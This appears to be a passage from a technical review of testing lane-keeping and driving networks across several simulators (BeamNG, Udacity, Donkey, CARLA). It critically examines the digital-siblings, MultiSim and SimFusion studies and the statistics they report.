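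The computer also affects whether a program keeps up. Licence restrictions forced Borg and colleagues to run PreScan on a laptop and Pro-SiVIC on a desktop. Some differences appear even between runs of one simulator on one machine. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) attributes them to physics computation, image rendering and how parallel processes interleave.

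### Detailed and simplified simulators

A more recent replay did not test lane keeping, but its numbers are useful. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues ran 592 traffic scenarios in both a detailed and a simplified simulator. One driving system, Autoware Mini, had to handle a crossing pedestrian or a car cutting in, and its detailed simulator was CARLA. The other, FrenetiX, changed lanes on a motorway, and its detailed simulator was BeamNG. In CARLA, Autoware Mini had to detect obstacles from laser scans, whereas the simplified simulator gave it their exact positions.

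The outcome was the same in both simulators for 78.5% of the Autoware Mini scenarios and 62.3% of the FrenetiX ones. Nearly all of the matching outcomes were passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. Of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, about 4% to 7% failed in both.

The figures that Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues report imply that the simplified simulators raised false alarms more often than they missed failures, although the paper states the reverse. Depending on the driving system, 6.5% or 9.3% of the simplified simulator's failures recurred in the detailed one, and 11.3% or 25.4% of the detailed simulator's failures recurred in the simplified one. Both rates count the same shared failures, so the simplified simulators must have reported more failures in total, and therefore more false alarms than misses.

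The simplified simulator also missed some failures. The researchers took a sample of the scenarios that their program had run only in that simulator, where they passed, and ran them in the detailed one. In the pedestrian-braking case 20% of them failed, and for FrenetiX 16% did. Such misses give developers false confidence. The gap between a detailed simulator and a simplified one is presumably wider than the gap between BeamNG and Udacity, so these figures are a poor guide to how often lane-keeping results would change.

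The lane-keeping comparisons by Biagiola and Sorokin and their colleagues do not include CARLA. Sorokin and colleagues name it as a possible extension and expect the main difficulty to be technical, because modern driving systems are usually tied to one simulator. Anyone who adds it will also have to repeat each test, because *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA to be potentially flaky.

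### Which simulator is right

Replaying tests in a second simulator can show that the two simulators disagree, but not which is closer to a real car. Across Borg and colleagues' 800 tests, PreScan recorded 441 violations and Pro-SiVIC recorded 352. PreScan may make pedestrians too hard to detect, or Pro-SiVIC may make them too easy to detect.

Adding a third simulator does not resolve the disagreement. Sorokin and colleagues recommend an odd number of simulators so that a majority can decide, and on the 70-metre road the network failed in most of them. A majority is good evidence only if the simulators' errors are independent, and Donkey and Udacity run on the same game engine. Running the autopilot on the disputed road might rule out the images as the whole explanation, but testers would still not know whether a real car could take that bend. To find out, they need measurements from a physical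 vehicle or from a simulation checked against one.

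## Predicting one simulator's failures from two others

Testers who have no physical car can still check simulators against a simulation of one particular vehicle. Biagiola and colleagues did this with the Donkey simulator, which they treat as the digital twin of the physical Donkey Car. They tested how well BeamNG and Udacity, which they call digital siblings, predict a lane-keeping network's failures in the twin, both separately and together. The method is meant for testers who have no twin, so it uses only road tests from the two siblings to make predictions. They ran the generated road tests in the twin only afterwards, to check the predictions.

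The 2023 preprint by Biagiola and colleagues covers only DAVE-2. The longer version, published in *Empirical Software Engineering* in 2024, also covers Chauffeur and Epoch.

### Filling a map with roads

The roads come from DeepHyperion, a program that uses a search method called MAP-Elites, which looks for the best solution of each kind rather than one best solution overall. DeepHyperion uses it to look for the road on which the network drives worst for each combination of number of turns and sharpest curvature. The result is a feature map with turns along one axis and curvature along the other. A road with three turns and a sharpest curvature of 0.2 belongs in the cell (3, 0.2).

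DeepHyperion starts with 20 random roads. The network drives each one, and the program records the smallest distance between the car and the edge of its lane. This margin is large if the car stays in the middle of its lane and negative if it leaves the lane. The program then repeatedly picks a road, moves its control points and has the network drive the new version. If the new road's cell is empty, the program stores the road there. If the cell is occupied, the program keeps the road with the smaller margin, but it never replaces a road on which the car has already failed.

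Suppose a cell holds a road on which the car kept a margin of 60 centimetres. A new road with a margin of 20 centimetres replaces it, and then a road on which the car leaves its lane by 10 centimetres replaces that one. The cell then stays the same, even if the car leaves its lane by half a metre on another road.

The map spreads the search over many kinds of road and keeps near-identical failures from counting many times, whereas a search for the single worst drive could spend most of its time on variations of one failing road. Each run keeps only the hardest road it found in each cell, so a cell's failure rate is not the rate for ordinary roads of that kind.

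Biagiola and colleagues trained each of the three networks once on plain simulator images and once on pseudo-real ones, which makes six cases. They ran DeepHyperion five times per case in each sibling, for 60 runs in total. After the 20 random roads, each run tried 150 more with plain images or 100 more with pseudo-real ones. The researchers report 10,260 generated tests, more than the 8,700 these settings add up to. The maps hold fewer roads than the runs generated, because each run leaves at most one road in a cell.

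### Multiplying the failure rates

Each sibling then drives the roads that DeepHyperion kept in the other, so that both siblings have results for the same roads. The failure rate of a cell in one sibling is

failure rate = (n₁ + n₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of roads in the cell that came from the search in BeamNG and in Udacity, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of those roads on which the network failed in the sibling in question.

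For example, suppose a cell holds five roads from each search. In BeamNG, the network fails on four of the BeamNG roads and one of the Udacity roads, so the rate is 5/10 = 0.5. In Udacity, it fails on two of the BeamNG roads and all five Udacity roads, so the rate is 0.7. The method multiplies the two rates to get a combined rate of 0.35. To check this prediction, the researchers have the network drive the same ten roads in the twin. If it fails on three of them, the rate there is 0.3.

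The product is high only if both rates are high. Biagiola and colleagues chose it because a failure that occurs in both siblings is more likely to come from the network, and such failures should get priority in the limited time available for field tests.

Two cells from DAVE-2 on plain images illustrate the rule. The first holds roads with three turns and a sharpest curvature of 0.25. The network never failed on these roads in BeamNG but did in Udacity. Even if the Udacity failure rate was 1, the product is 0 × 1 = 0, so the rule predicts no failures in the twin. The network completed all these roads there, so the rule was right to dismiss the Udacity failures as a false alarm.

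The other cell holds roads with a single turn of curvature 0.23, a radius of about 4.3 metres. The network failed on all of them in both siblings, so the predicted failure rate is 1 × 1 = 1. In the twin it failed on half. Biagiola and colleagues count this as a success, which is fair if the aim is to find the kinds of road that cause trouble. But the predicted failure rate is twice the actual one. The rate was too high in both siblings, so combining them could not correct the error.

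If the failure rate in either sibling is zero, the combined rate is zero, however high the other rate is. If the network had failed in the twin on the three-turn roads, the rule would have missed a real weakness that appeared in Udacity. The rule therefore reduces false alarms at the risk of missing more failures. That suits a team that can run only a few field tests, but not one that wants to find every dangerous road.

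The rule also compares cells, not individual roads. If the network fails on half of a cell's roads in each sibling, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, whether or not they are the same roads. The researchers could have counted shared failures directly, because the network drove every road in both siblings.

Multiplying also lowers every rate between 0 and 1. The method allows any number of siblings, and the effect grows with each one. If the network failed on 80% of a cell's roads in each of five simulators, the combined rate would be 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. Biagiola and colleagues leave other ways of combining the siblings to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the product predicts better than a simple average.

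Sorokin and colleagues, who later used digital siblings as a baseline for their own method, criticize the approach for combining the two simulators only after the search. During the search, each road runs in only one simulator, so DeepHyperion may refine roads that are difficult only in that simulator.

### How well the product predicts the twin

Biagiola and colleagues compare the predicted failure rates with the twin's rates cell by cell, using two measures. The first is the Pearson correlation, r. The second is how well the predictions identify dangerous cells, meaning those where the network fails on at least one of the cell's roads in the twin.

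Suppose that 10 of 80 cells are dangerous and a tester flags the 8 with the highest predicted rates. If 6 of those 8 are dangerous, precision is 6/8 = 75% and recall, the share of dangerous cells found, is 6/10 = 60%. Flagging more cells raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises this trade-off over every cut-off. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of cells that are dangerous. In the study, failing cells were about 10% to 20% as common as passing ones, so a random ranking would score between about 0.1 and 0.2.

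| Network and images | BeamNG: r | Udacity: r | Both: r | BeamNG: area | Udacity: area | Both: area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAVE-2, plain | 0.650 | 0.583 | **0.710** | 0.654 | 0.512 | **0.684** |
| Chauffeur, plain | **0.733** | 0.588 | 0.700 | **0.774** | 0.715 | 0.742 |
| Epoch, plain | 0.561 | 0.428 | **0.571** | 0.599 | 0.604 | **0.622** |
| DAVE-2, pseudo-real | 0.391 | 0.377 | **0.457** | **0.403** | 0.306 | 0.398 |
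| Chauffeur, pseudo-real | 0.417 | 0.337 | **0.422** | 0.481 | 0.300 | **0.496** |
| Epoch, pseudo-real | 0.469 | **0.521** | 0.450 | 0.586 | 0.565 | **0.641** |

The pair has the highest correlation in four of the six cases and the largest area in four, though not the same four. All the areas are well above those of a random ranking, so even one general-purpose simulator gives useful information about which kinds of road are dangerous in another.

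The pair's correlation is only slightly higher than BeamNG's, by 0.06 for DAVE-2 on plain images but by only 0.01 for Epoch and 0.005 for Chauffeur on pseudo-real images. These differences may be due to chance. The reported correlations and p-values imply that each correlation was calculated from roughly 80 cells, though the search generated thousands of tests. With 80 cells, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.58 to 0.80 for the pair's correlation of 0.710 and about 0.50 to 0.76 for BeamNG's 0.650. The reported p-values show only that each correlation differs from zero, not that the pair's is higher than BeamNG's. The overlap between the intervals does not prove that the two are equally good either, especially as both predictions use the same roads.

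The strongest result for DAVE-2, a correlation of 0.71, means that the combined rate accounts for about half of the variation in the twin's failure rate from cell to cell (0.71² ≈ 0.50). Some of the rest may be chance, because a cell holds only a handful of roads. If a cell holds four, one drive with a different outcome changes its failure rate by 25 percentage points and can turn a safe cell into a dangerous one for the precision-recall measure. Repeating the drives in the twin would show how much of the variation is due to chance, but Biagiola and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

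### Near misses as a predictor

A failure rate does not distinguish a car that nearly left its lane from one that drove perfectly. Biagiola and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the twin's failures from how well the network drove in the siblings. They took the maximum cross-track error on each road, rescaled these values to between 0 and 1, and averaged them over the roads in each cell.

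They combined the two simulators' scores by taking the smaller one instead of the product. A cell that scores 0.3 in BeamNG and 0.8 in Udacity therefore gets 0.3. The combined score is high only if the car strayed far from the centre in both.

With this predictor, the pair's correlation with the twin's failure rate is lower than BeamNG's and higher than Udacity's in all six cases. For DAVE-2 on plain images, the correlation is 0.621 for BeamNG, 0.429 for Udacity and 0.553 for the pair.

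The pair does better by precision-recall area. It beats both siblings in two cases, ties with BeamNG in three, and loses to Udacity in one (Epoch on pseudo-real images). For Chauffeur on plain images, the pair and BeamNG have almost identical results, with correlations of 0.792 and 0.798 and an area of 0.940 each. This would be expected if the car strayed less in BeamNG than in Udacity in most cells, because the smaller value would then usually be BeamNG's.

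Near misses helped most with Chauffeur on plain images, where they raised BeamNG's area from 0.774 to 0.940. The effect was smaller or negative for the other networks. BeamNG's correlation for Epoch on plain images fell from 0.561 to 0.511 when driving quality replaced the failure rate.

Some failures have no warning signs in either of the other two simulators. Biagiola and colleagues' preprint describes a type of road with one turn of curvature 0.14 (a radius of about 7 metres) on which DAVE-2 with pseudo-real images failed in the twin but showed no sign of trouble in BeamNG or Udacity. That turn is much gentler than those in the two cells that illustrate the product rule, so a tester who expected failures only on the sharpest roads would also have missed this one.

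### Steering errors on recorded images

The researchers also compared each network's steering errors across the simulators to see how close the siblings' error distributions are to the twin's. They measured the errors against the autopilot's steering on a total of about 26,000 images, recorded in the three simulators as the autopilot drove 20 roads.

Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, the area between the two cumulative distribution curves:

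W(A, B) = ∫ |F_A(x) − F_B(x)| dx

Here F_A(x) is the share of errors in simulator A that are no larger than x. If every error in A were 0.02 larger than the corresponding error in B, W would be 0.02, or 1% of the full steering range of −1 to +1.

For DAVE-2 on pseudo-real images, the distance from the twin was 0.033 for BeamNG, 0.022 for Udacity and 0.010 for the two combined. Pooling helped because the errors happened to be too small in BeamNG and too large in Udacity. If both simulators had produced errors that were too small, the pooled distribution would have been no closer to the twin's than the better of the two.

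Biagiola and colleagues conclude that the pair matched the twin better than either sibling did in five of the six cases. By their reported distances, it did so in four, because Udacity was closer to the twin than the pair was for both DAVE-2 and Epoch on plain images. They also describe the pair's errors as statistically indistinguishable from the twin's, but in two of the six cases the p-value was 0.053, just above their 0.05 threshold for calling the distributions different.

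Even where this result holds, it supports averaging the siblings rather than multiplying their failure rates. When one sibling is too easy and the other too hard, pooling their errors gives a result between the two. The product of their failure rates is no higher than the easier sibling's rate. If the twin's failure rate on a certain kind of road lies between the siblings' rates, the product will therefore underestimate it.

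### Plain and pseudo-real images

For the pseudo-real cases, the researchers trained a separate image translator, a CycleGAN, for each simulator, using photographs of the same physical track in their laboratory. Because the translated images from all three simulators were made to look like the same track, one might expect the networks to behave more alike across simulators.

However, the correlations for failure rates were lower with pseudo-real images in eight of nine comparisons, all except Epoch in Udacity. The pair's correlation for DAVE-2 fell from 0.710 to 0.457. With driving quality as the predictor, the correlations fell for DAVE-2 and Chauffeur but rose slightly for Epoch.

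Poorer driving on ordinary roads does not explain the drop. On 25 random roads in the twin, the networks trained on pseudo-real images finished 96% (DAVE-2), 92% (Chauffeur) and 96% (Epoch), compared with 84%, 72% and 52% for those trained on plain images. Yet Biagiola and colleagues found that DAVE-2 drove worse in the twin with pseudo-real images on the roads that DeepHyperion selected. They suggest that plain simulator images are easier for a network to process, which is hard to reconcile with the results on random roads.

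The translators may have lowered the correlation between simulators. Their real-world training images were 5,000 photographs of one track with only four curves. A network can drive well on ordinary bends that the translator reproduces accurately, yet fail on a sharp bend that the translator distorts. Each simulator has its own translator, and each translator may distort different bends. The researchers did not test this. They chose the translators by looking at the results, and they treat the networks' good driving as indirect evidence that the translators preserve what matters.

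The preprint's pseudo-real results were much weaker than the journal version's. For DAVE-2, Biagiola and colleagues reported correlations in the preprint of 0.194 for BeamNG, 0.077 for Udacity and 0.193 for the pair, none of them statistically significant. The journal version reports 0.391, 0.377 and 0.457, all significant, and does not explain the change. The plain-image correlations and the steering errors on recorded pseudo-real images are the same in both versions, so it seems that the network stayed the same and the road tests changed. If a new set of road tests can at least double the correlation, the pseudo-real figures for the other two networks may be just as unstable.

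### What the second simulator adds

Biagiola and colleagues argue for using the pair to reduce risk, without claiming that it always predicts best. A tester without a twin cannot know whether BeamNG or Udacity predicts failures better, and using both guards against relying on the worse one. Their failure-rate results support this. The pair's correlation was higher than the worse sibling's in five of six cases, and its area under the precision-recall curve was larger in all six. The exception for correlation was Epoch on pseudo-real images, where the pair's 0.450 was below both siblings' correlations.

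Simple averages over the six cases show how much protection the pair gives:

| Predictor | Average r | Average precision-recall area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate, BeamNG | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Failure rate, Udacity | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Failure rate, both | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Driving quality, BeamNG | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Driving quality, Udacity | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Driving quality, both | 0.52 | 0.66 |

With failure rates, adding BeamNG to Udacity raises the correlation by about 0.08 and the area by about 0.10, while adding Udacity to BeamNG raises each by about 0.01. BeamNG alone, using driving quality, predicts failures about as well as the two simulators together using failure rates.

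Even the BeamNG-only results depend partly on Udacity. Each sibling's map includes the roads that DeepHyperion found in the other, because the researchers needed all the maps to cover the same roads. A tester with only BeamNG would have only the roads found there. The researchers did not measure how well that tester would do, so the second simulator may be more useful as a source of roads than these averages suggest.

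The tester also could not have picked BeamNG in advance by comparing the software. Donkey shares its game engine and type of car body with Udacity, yet BeamNG usually predicted the Donkey results better. Biagiola and colleagues wanted siblings with different physics so that each could make up for the other's weaknesses, but for the three networks in this study, BeamNG made up for Udacity's weaknesses more than the reverse.

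### A twin that is also a simulator

The study measures how well two simulators predict a third. Extending the result to a real car requires assuming that the Donkey simulator behaves like the physical Donkey Car. Biagiola and colleagues support this assumption with Stocco and colleagues' finding that the distributions of steering angles matched. However, the cross-track errors, which determine whether a road test fails, did not match in the same study.

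A match between distributions of steering angles is also weak evidence that the car steered at the same times. A car that turns into every bend half a second late may use the same steering angles in the same proportions as one that turns in on time, but it will run wide.

The evidence also comes from different kinds of driving. The physical car drove on a single track with four bends, whereas the digital siblings study uses many roads that DeepHyperion deliberately made difficult. A simulator may be accurate on gentle bends but inaccurate on roads where the tyres start to slide, which is where failures concentrate.

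Even a good match between the twin and the car would not guarantee that the siblings predict the car's failures, because correlation does not pass reliably along a chain. If the siblings correlate with the twin at r₁ and the twin with the car at r₂, then the correlation between the siblings and the car can be as low as

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

The pair's highest correlation when failure rates are the predictor is r₁ = 0.71. If the twin's failure rates correlated with the car's at r₂ = 0.7, the lower limit would be 0.50 − 0.50, or about zero. The real correlation would probably be higher. If the siblings' errors in predicting the twin were unrelated to the twin's errors in predicting the car, it would be 0.71 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5. But r₂ is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to build the generated roads at the small car's scale and count the physical car's failures on them.

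## Searching for failing roads in several simulators at once

Digital siblings combine two simulators only after each has finished its own search. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), the study with the 70-metre road, compares simulators during the search. Its program, MultiSim, has the network drive every new road in two simulators and uses both results to choose which roads to develop further. The aim is to find simulator-agnostic failures, which are roads where the network fails in every simulator used in the test.

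The researchers tried all three pairs of BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity and tested DAVE-2, the vision transformer and TCP. Each search had six hours.

### One round of the search

MultiSim starts with 20 random roads, each coded as five angles and five lengths. It measures every angle against a fixed line on the map rather than against the previous segment, so changing one segment's angle alters the bends on either side of it. One 70-metre road has the angles −90, −110, 173, −120 and −140. It turns by 20 degrees, then 77 the same way, then 67 the opposite way, and finally 20 in the original direction. Lowering the third angle from 173 to 165 sharpens the two middle bends to 85 and 75 degrees and leaves the directions of the other segments unchanged.

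The network drives each road in both simulators. The program records the largest cross-track error (XTE) of each drive, and stops a drive early if the car gets more than 3 metres from the lane centre. It then gives the road four scores:

F(road) = (−XTE₁, −XTE₂, |XTE₁ − XTE₂|, −novelty)

Lower is better for all four scores. The first two reward roads on which the car strays far in either simulator. The third is the gap between the simulators, or the average distance between them if there are more than two. The fourth, novelty, is the road's distance from an archive of earlier roads, and it stops the search from producing the same road repeatedly.

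The search adds a road to the archive if its distance from the nearest archived road exceeds a threshold. Sorokin and colleagues set this threshold at 4.5 and describe rescaling each of a road's ten numbers to between 0 and 1 before measuring distances. But roads rescaled this way can be at most √10 ≈ 3.2 apart, so the search could never add a second road. The program presumably measures distance on some other scale.

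With four scores there is usually no single best road. The program therefore ranks roads by dominance. One road dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Four invented roads show how this works, leaving novelty aside:

| Road | Largest XTE in BeamNG | Largest XTE in Donkey | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 2.9 m | 1.0 m | 1.9 m |
| Q | 2.5 m | 2.4 m | 0.1 m |
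| R | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0 m |
| S | 2.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |

Q dominates S, because the car strays further on Q in both simulators and the gap is smaller. No road dominates P, Q or R, because the car strays furthest on P in BeamNG and on Q in Donkey, and R has the smallest gap. The car fails when it is more than 2.2 metres from the lane centre, and it fails in both simulators only on Q.

R is an easy road that the search keeps only because the two simulators agree on it. Without the gap score, Q would dominate R as well, and the search would probably drop R. The two XTE scores already favour roads that are hard in both simulators, and the study includes no comparison without the gap score, so it is not clear how much the gap score helps.

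To make new roads, the program picks parents from the better-ranked existing roads. Crossover cuts two parents at the same segment and swaps everything after the cut. Mutation changes the length of one segment or changes its angle by a few degrees. If a new road crosses itself, leaves the map or bends too sharply between segments, the program replaces it with a random one. After testing the new roads, it ranks them and keeps the best. It also replaces some of the dominated roads with random ones to keep the population varied, a step called repopulation. The cycle repeats until the six hours are over. The program then lists every tested road on which the network failed in both simulators.

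MultiSim ranks roads on four scores, while a search in one simulator needs only two, XTE and novelty. If scores were unrelated, about 3 or 4 roads in a random set of 20 would be non-dominated on two scores, and about 11 on four. MultiSim's scores are related, since it calculates the gap from the two XTEs, but its ranking still separates good roads from mediocre ones less sharply. It also has to run each road twice, so it can try only about half as many roads in six hours as a search in one simulator, unless the two simulators run in parallel, which Sorokin and colleagues suggest as an improvement.

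### Checking failures in a simulator the search did not use

Sorokin and colleagues check only a sample of the failures. They sort the roads into a feature map and pick three failing roads at random from each cell that has any. They rerun each sampled road five times in every simulator that the search did not use, and call the failure "valid" if the car fails every time. The validity rate is the share of sampled failures that are valid.

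In one example map, 412 roads fall into 48 cells, and 13 of the cells contain failures. At most three roads from each failing cell go forward for checking, so this map would supply no more than 39, however many failures the search had found. The number of confirmed failures therefore depends mostly on how many kinds of road fail. Sampling five roads per cell did not change the results significantly.

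The researchers needed about 84 hours to check 304 failures, or 17 minutes each, on top of the 540 hours that the searches for DAVE-2 took.

### Rates, counts and times

For DAVE-2, Sorokin and colleagues ran every method ten times. On average, 70% of MultiSim's sampled failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in a single simulator. The 51% improvement they report for MultiSim over single-simulator testing compares the 70% and 47% rates, not the number of failures found.

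The 70% is an average over three simulator pairs, whose rates varied widely. BeamNG with Donkey reached 99% and BeamNG with Udacity reached 55%, which implies about 56% for Udacity with Donkey. BeamNG alone had a higher rate than BeamNG with Udacity, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

How often failures recur in a third simulator depends on the driving network as well as the pair of simulators used in the search. When the search used BeamNG and Donkey, 98% of the vision transformer's sampled failures recurred in Udacity, but only 26% of TCP's did. The "nearly 100%" in the paper's conclusion therefore holds only for one pair of simulators and two of the three networks. For TCP, the best pair was BeamNG and Udacity.

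Sorokin and colleagues suggest that pairing BeamNG with Donkey better exposes control faults, because the two model the car's body differently, and that pairing BeamNG with Udacity better exposes perception faults, because the two draw and film the road differently. But BeamNG differs from both Donkey and Udacity in its car body and its game engine, so these differences do not explain why each pair would expose a different kind of fault. A tester with a new network would have to try several pairs to find the best one, and would need the third simulator to judge them.

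MultiSim compares less well on the number of valid failures. With BeamNG and Donkey, it found an average of 23 for DAVE-2 per run, about as many as a search in BeamNG, Donkey or Udacity alone. The p-values for these three comparisons lie between 0.83 and 1.00, and Udacity alone had the highest average. MultiSim with BeamNG and Udacity found significantly fewer valid failures than either simulator alone. The counts vary widely between runs. The standard deviation for BeamNG with Donkey was 13, more than half the average, so ten runs could have revealed only a large difference.

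The average time until the search came across its first valid failure, converted from shares of the six-hour budget, was:

| Simulators | One simulator | MultiSim | Digital siblings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeamNG | 1.5 h | | |
| Udacity | 1.4 h | | |
| Donkey | 1.3 h | | |
| BeamNG and Donkey | | 2.4 h | 3.4 h |
| BeamNG and Udacity | | 3.3 h | 2.0 h |
| Udacity and Donkey | | 2.1 h | 2.4 h |

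Sorokin and colleagues describe MultiSim as comparable to a single simulator for the two pairs that include BeamNG, because most of the comparisons showed no significant difference. But every pair was slower on average than every single simulator, and Donkey alone was significantly faster than all three pairs. These times don't include checking which failures are valid, so someone who searches in one simulator has a valid failure after an hour and a half but cannot yet tell it from the others.

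The digital-siblings times are hard to interpret. In this version of the method, each simulator uses a quarter of the budget to search for failing roads, and the other half goes to rerunning each simulator's roads in the other. Sorokin and colleagues say they count a failure as found only during those reruns, so the earliest possible time would be three hours. Two of the three reported averages are shorter than that, so they must have been counted in some other way.

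The digital-siblings baseline also differs from the method Biagiola and colleagues designed. It uses MultiSim's genetic algorithm instead of DeepHyperion and keeps roads that fail in both simulators instead of multiplying failure rates. Because the baseline is otherwise nearly the same as MultiSim, comparing the two is a good test of what joint search adds, but a weaker test of the original method.

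### Why the validity rates are not comparable

Before anyone calculates a rate, a MultiSim failure has already occurred in two simulators and only has to be tested in one more, while a failure found in a single simulator has to be tested in two more.

Suppose DAVE-2 fails on 100 roads in BeamNG. It also fails on 50 of them in Donkey, and on 45 of those 50, but none of the others, in Udacity. If failures are checked in Udacity, a search in BeamNG alone would have a validity rate of 45%. A search in BeamNG and Donkey that tried the same 100 roads would drop the 50 that pass in Donkey, so its validity rate would be 90% (45 out of 50), even though both searches found the same 45 valid failures.

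In general, with B, D and U for the three simulators,

P(fails in D and U | fails in B) = P(fails in D | fails in B) × P(fails in U | fails in B and D)

The left-hand side corresponds to the single-simulator rate and the last factor to MultiSim's. Because the factor between them cannot exceed 1, a pair's rate cannot be lower than the single simulator's on the same roads, apart from chance variation between drives. But BeamNG with Udacity had a lower rate than BeamNG alone. Either that was noise, which is consistent with the p-value of 0.77, or the joint search led to worse roads. A search that includes Udacity may favour bends that are hard mainly for the Udacity car, because its steering is weaker.

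Digital siblings and MultiSim can be compared directly because both require a failure in two simulators and then check it in a third. With BeamNG and Donkey, their validity rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.72). The 99% validity rate therefore seems to come from requiring a road to fail in both simulators, which a tester can also do after the search. MultiSim's joint search did find significantly more valid failures than digital siblings with the same pair (p = 0.04), and across all pairs Sorokin and colleagues put the gain at 54%.

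Comparing the methods by their counts of valid failures is fairer, since every counted failure has recurred in all three simulators. The comparison is still not perfectly equal, because MultiSim's failures must pass the five-drive test once rather than twice, which is easier for a flaky road.

A high validity rate still saves testing time. At an average rate of 47%, a tester who wants 23 valid failures has to check about 49 roads, which takes about 14 hours at 17 minutes each. At 99%, checking takes about six and a half hours, or no time if the tester trusts the search and skips the checks. The time saved would exceed the length of the search. It would be smaller if the tester stopped checking a road as soon as the car completed one drive without leaving its lane, as the five-out-of-five rule permits.

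A fair comparison would give every method the same total time for searching and checking combined, and count the failures each one confirms. Sorokin and colleagues' experiment is further from this than their advice to other researchers, which is that anyone who searches in one simulator should at least rerun the final failures in another.

### Predicting which roads the simulators will disagree on

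MultiSim still spends much of its time on roads that fail in one simulator and pass in the other. Sorokin and colleagues trained a program to predict these disagreements from a road's angles and lengths so that MultiSim could skip those roads.

For DAVE-2 they used the roads from five ordinary searches with BeamNG and Donkey, and from five more in which they reversed the gap score to look for disagreements. This gave them 580 roads on which the simulators agreed and 572 on which they disagreed. Of the five types of model they tried, the best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. It was right about 83% of the time. Its area under the ROC curve, the chance that it scores a random disagreement higher than a random agreement, was 0.89 for DAVE-2, 0.81 for the vision transformer and 0.86 for TCP.

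In the extended version of MultiSim, the forest examines every new road. If it puts the probability of disagreement above 70%, the program discards the road. These are the averages for BeamNG with Donkey, over ten runs for DAVE-2 and six for each of the other networks:

| Network | Predictor | Valid failures per run | Validity rate | Budget used before first valid failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
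| DAVE-2 | without | 23.0 | 98.5% | 39.7% |
| DAVE-2 | with | 25.3 | 92.9% | 34.0% |
| Vision transformer | without | 15.5 | 98.1% | 34.2% |
| Vision transformer | with | 15.8 | 97.9% | 43% |
| TCP | without | 4.1 | 25.9% | 40.6% |
| TCP | with | 8.3 | 44.3% | 39.8% |

Sorokin and colleagues state that the predictor raised both the number of valid failures and the validity rate by about 38% on average. The number of valid failures did rise by about 38%, but nearly all of that comes from TCP, where it doubled from a very low base. It rose by 10% for DAVE-2 and 2% for the transformer. The validity rate rose by about 22% on average, again because of TCP, and fell slightly for the other two. For DAVE-2, the drop from 98.5% to 92.9% seems to be the only statistically significant change.

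The clearest benefit is that results vary less between searches. The standard deviation of the number of valid failures fell from 13.1 to 7.3 for DAVE-2 and from 8.3 to 2.0 for the transformer, so a team that can run only one search is less likely to get a poor result.

The comparison leaves out the time needed to collect the training data. The five searches for disagreements took 30 hours if they ran for the usual six hours each. With the predictor, DAVE-2's first valid failure came about 20 minutes earlier, a difference that may be due to chance. Counting only that saving, a team would need nearly 90 searches to make up the 30 hours. The predictor was also trained on more than a thousand earlier roads, while ordinary MultiSim starts with no earlier data. Since the predictor was trained on one network's drives, a team that retrains the network may have to collect the data again.

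The 83% accuracy may also be too optimistic. Genetic search produces many similar roads, and if the researchers split them at random, the training data would include roads much like the test roads. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues checked whether accuracy dropped on new scenarios in SimFusion, their program that switches between a simplified and a detailed simulator. They took a few new traffic scenarios from each search and ran them in whichever simulator had not yet tested them. In the pedestrian-braking case, the share of simulator agreements that their predictor recognised fell from 97% in cross-validation to 72% during the search. In the motorway case, performance hardly changed. They checked only ten scenarios per setup, so these figures are rough.

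MultiSim discards a road when it predicts that the simulators are likely to disagree, while SimFusion runs such a scenario in the detailed simulator and accepts the result. Discarding these roads makes sense if no simulator is better than the others. If one is more realistic, the disagreements are the cases where its result is worth having.

The evaluation of SimFusion also avoids the problem with MultiSim's validity rates, because Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues confirmed every method's failures in the same detailed simulator and compared the counts. A search in the simplified simulator alone found an average of 8 confirmed failures per run, a search in the detailed simulator alone found 74, and SimFusion found 156. SimFusion's advantage over a version that chose simulators at random instead of using the predictor was 17% for one driving system and 22% for the other. Most of the gain over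 the detailed simulator therefore seems to come from also searching in a faster simulator, and only a small part from the predictions.

Collecting the training data took 7.4 hours for the Autoware Mini system. Spread over six searches, this raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still less than the 99 seconds for the best-known alternative tested, which predicts the test result itself. But the detailed simulator is used both in the search and to evaluate its results, so a fault in that simulator would affect both.

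### Whether agreement points to a fault in the network

Sorokin and colleagues use the word "valid" on the assumption that a failure in all three simulators is a real defect in the network. Donkey and Udacity could share errors because they use the same game engine, while the company BeamNG (2021) says it built its simulator's physics engine itself.

Shared errors between Donkey and Udacity don't explain the results for DAVE-2, though. If the two simulators behaved alike, failures found with BeamNG and Udacity should recur in Donkey about as often as failures found with BeamNG and Donkey recur in Udacity, but the rates were 55% and 99%. A simpler explanation is that Udacity is the hardest of the three for DAVE-2 on these roads, so the car fails there on nearly every road where it fails in the other two, and on many more. Sorokin and colleagues similarly conjecture that the Udacity car's weaker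 steering made Udacity look reliable for checking failures but misleading when used as one of the simulators in the search.

If so, the 99% validity rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because a simulator in which nearly every sharp road causes a failure will reproduce nearly every failure found elsewhere. One could test this by having DAVE-2 drive equally sharp roads in Udacity on which it kept to its lane in BeamNG and Donkey. If it left its lane on most of those too, it would be no surprise that the failures from BeamNG and Donkey recur in Udacity. Some roads do not cause a failure in Udacity, as the 70-metre one shows, though with a 99% validity rate such roads should be rare. Failures also do not always recur in Udacity for TCP, which steers harder in bends than the other networks and may partly make up for the car's weaker steering.

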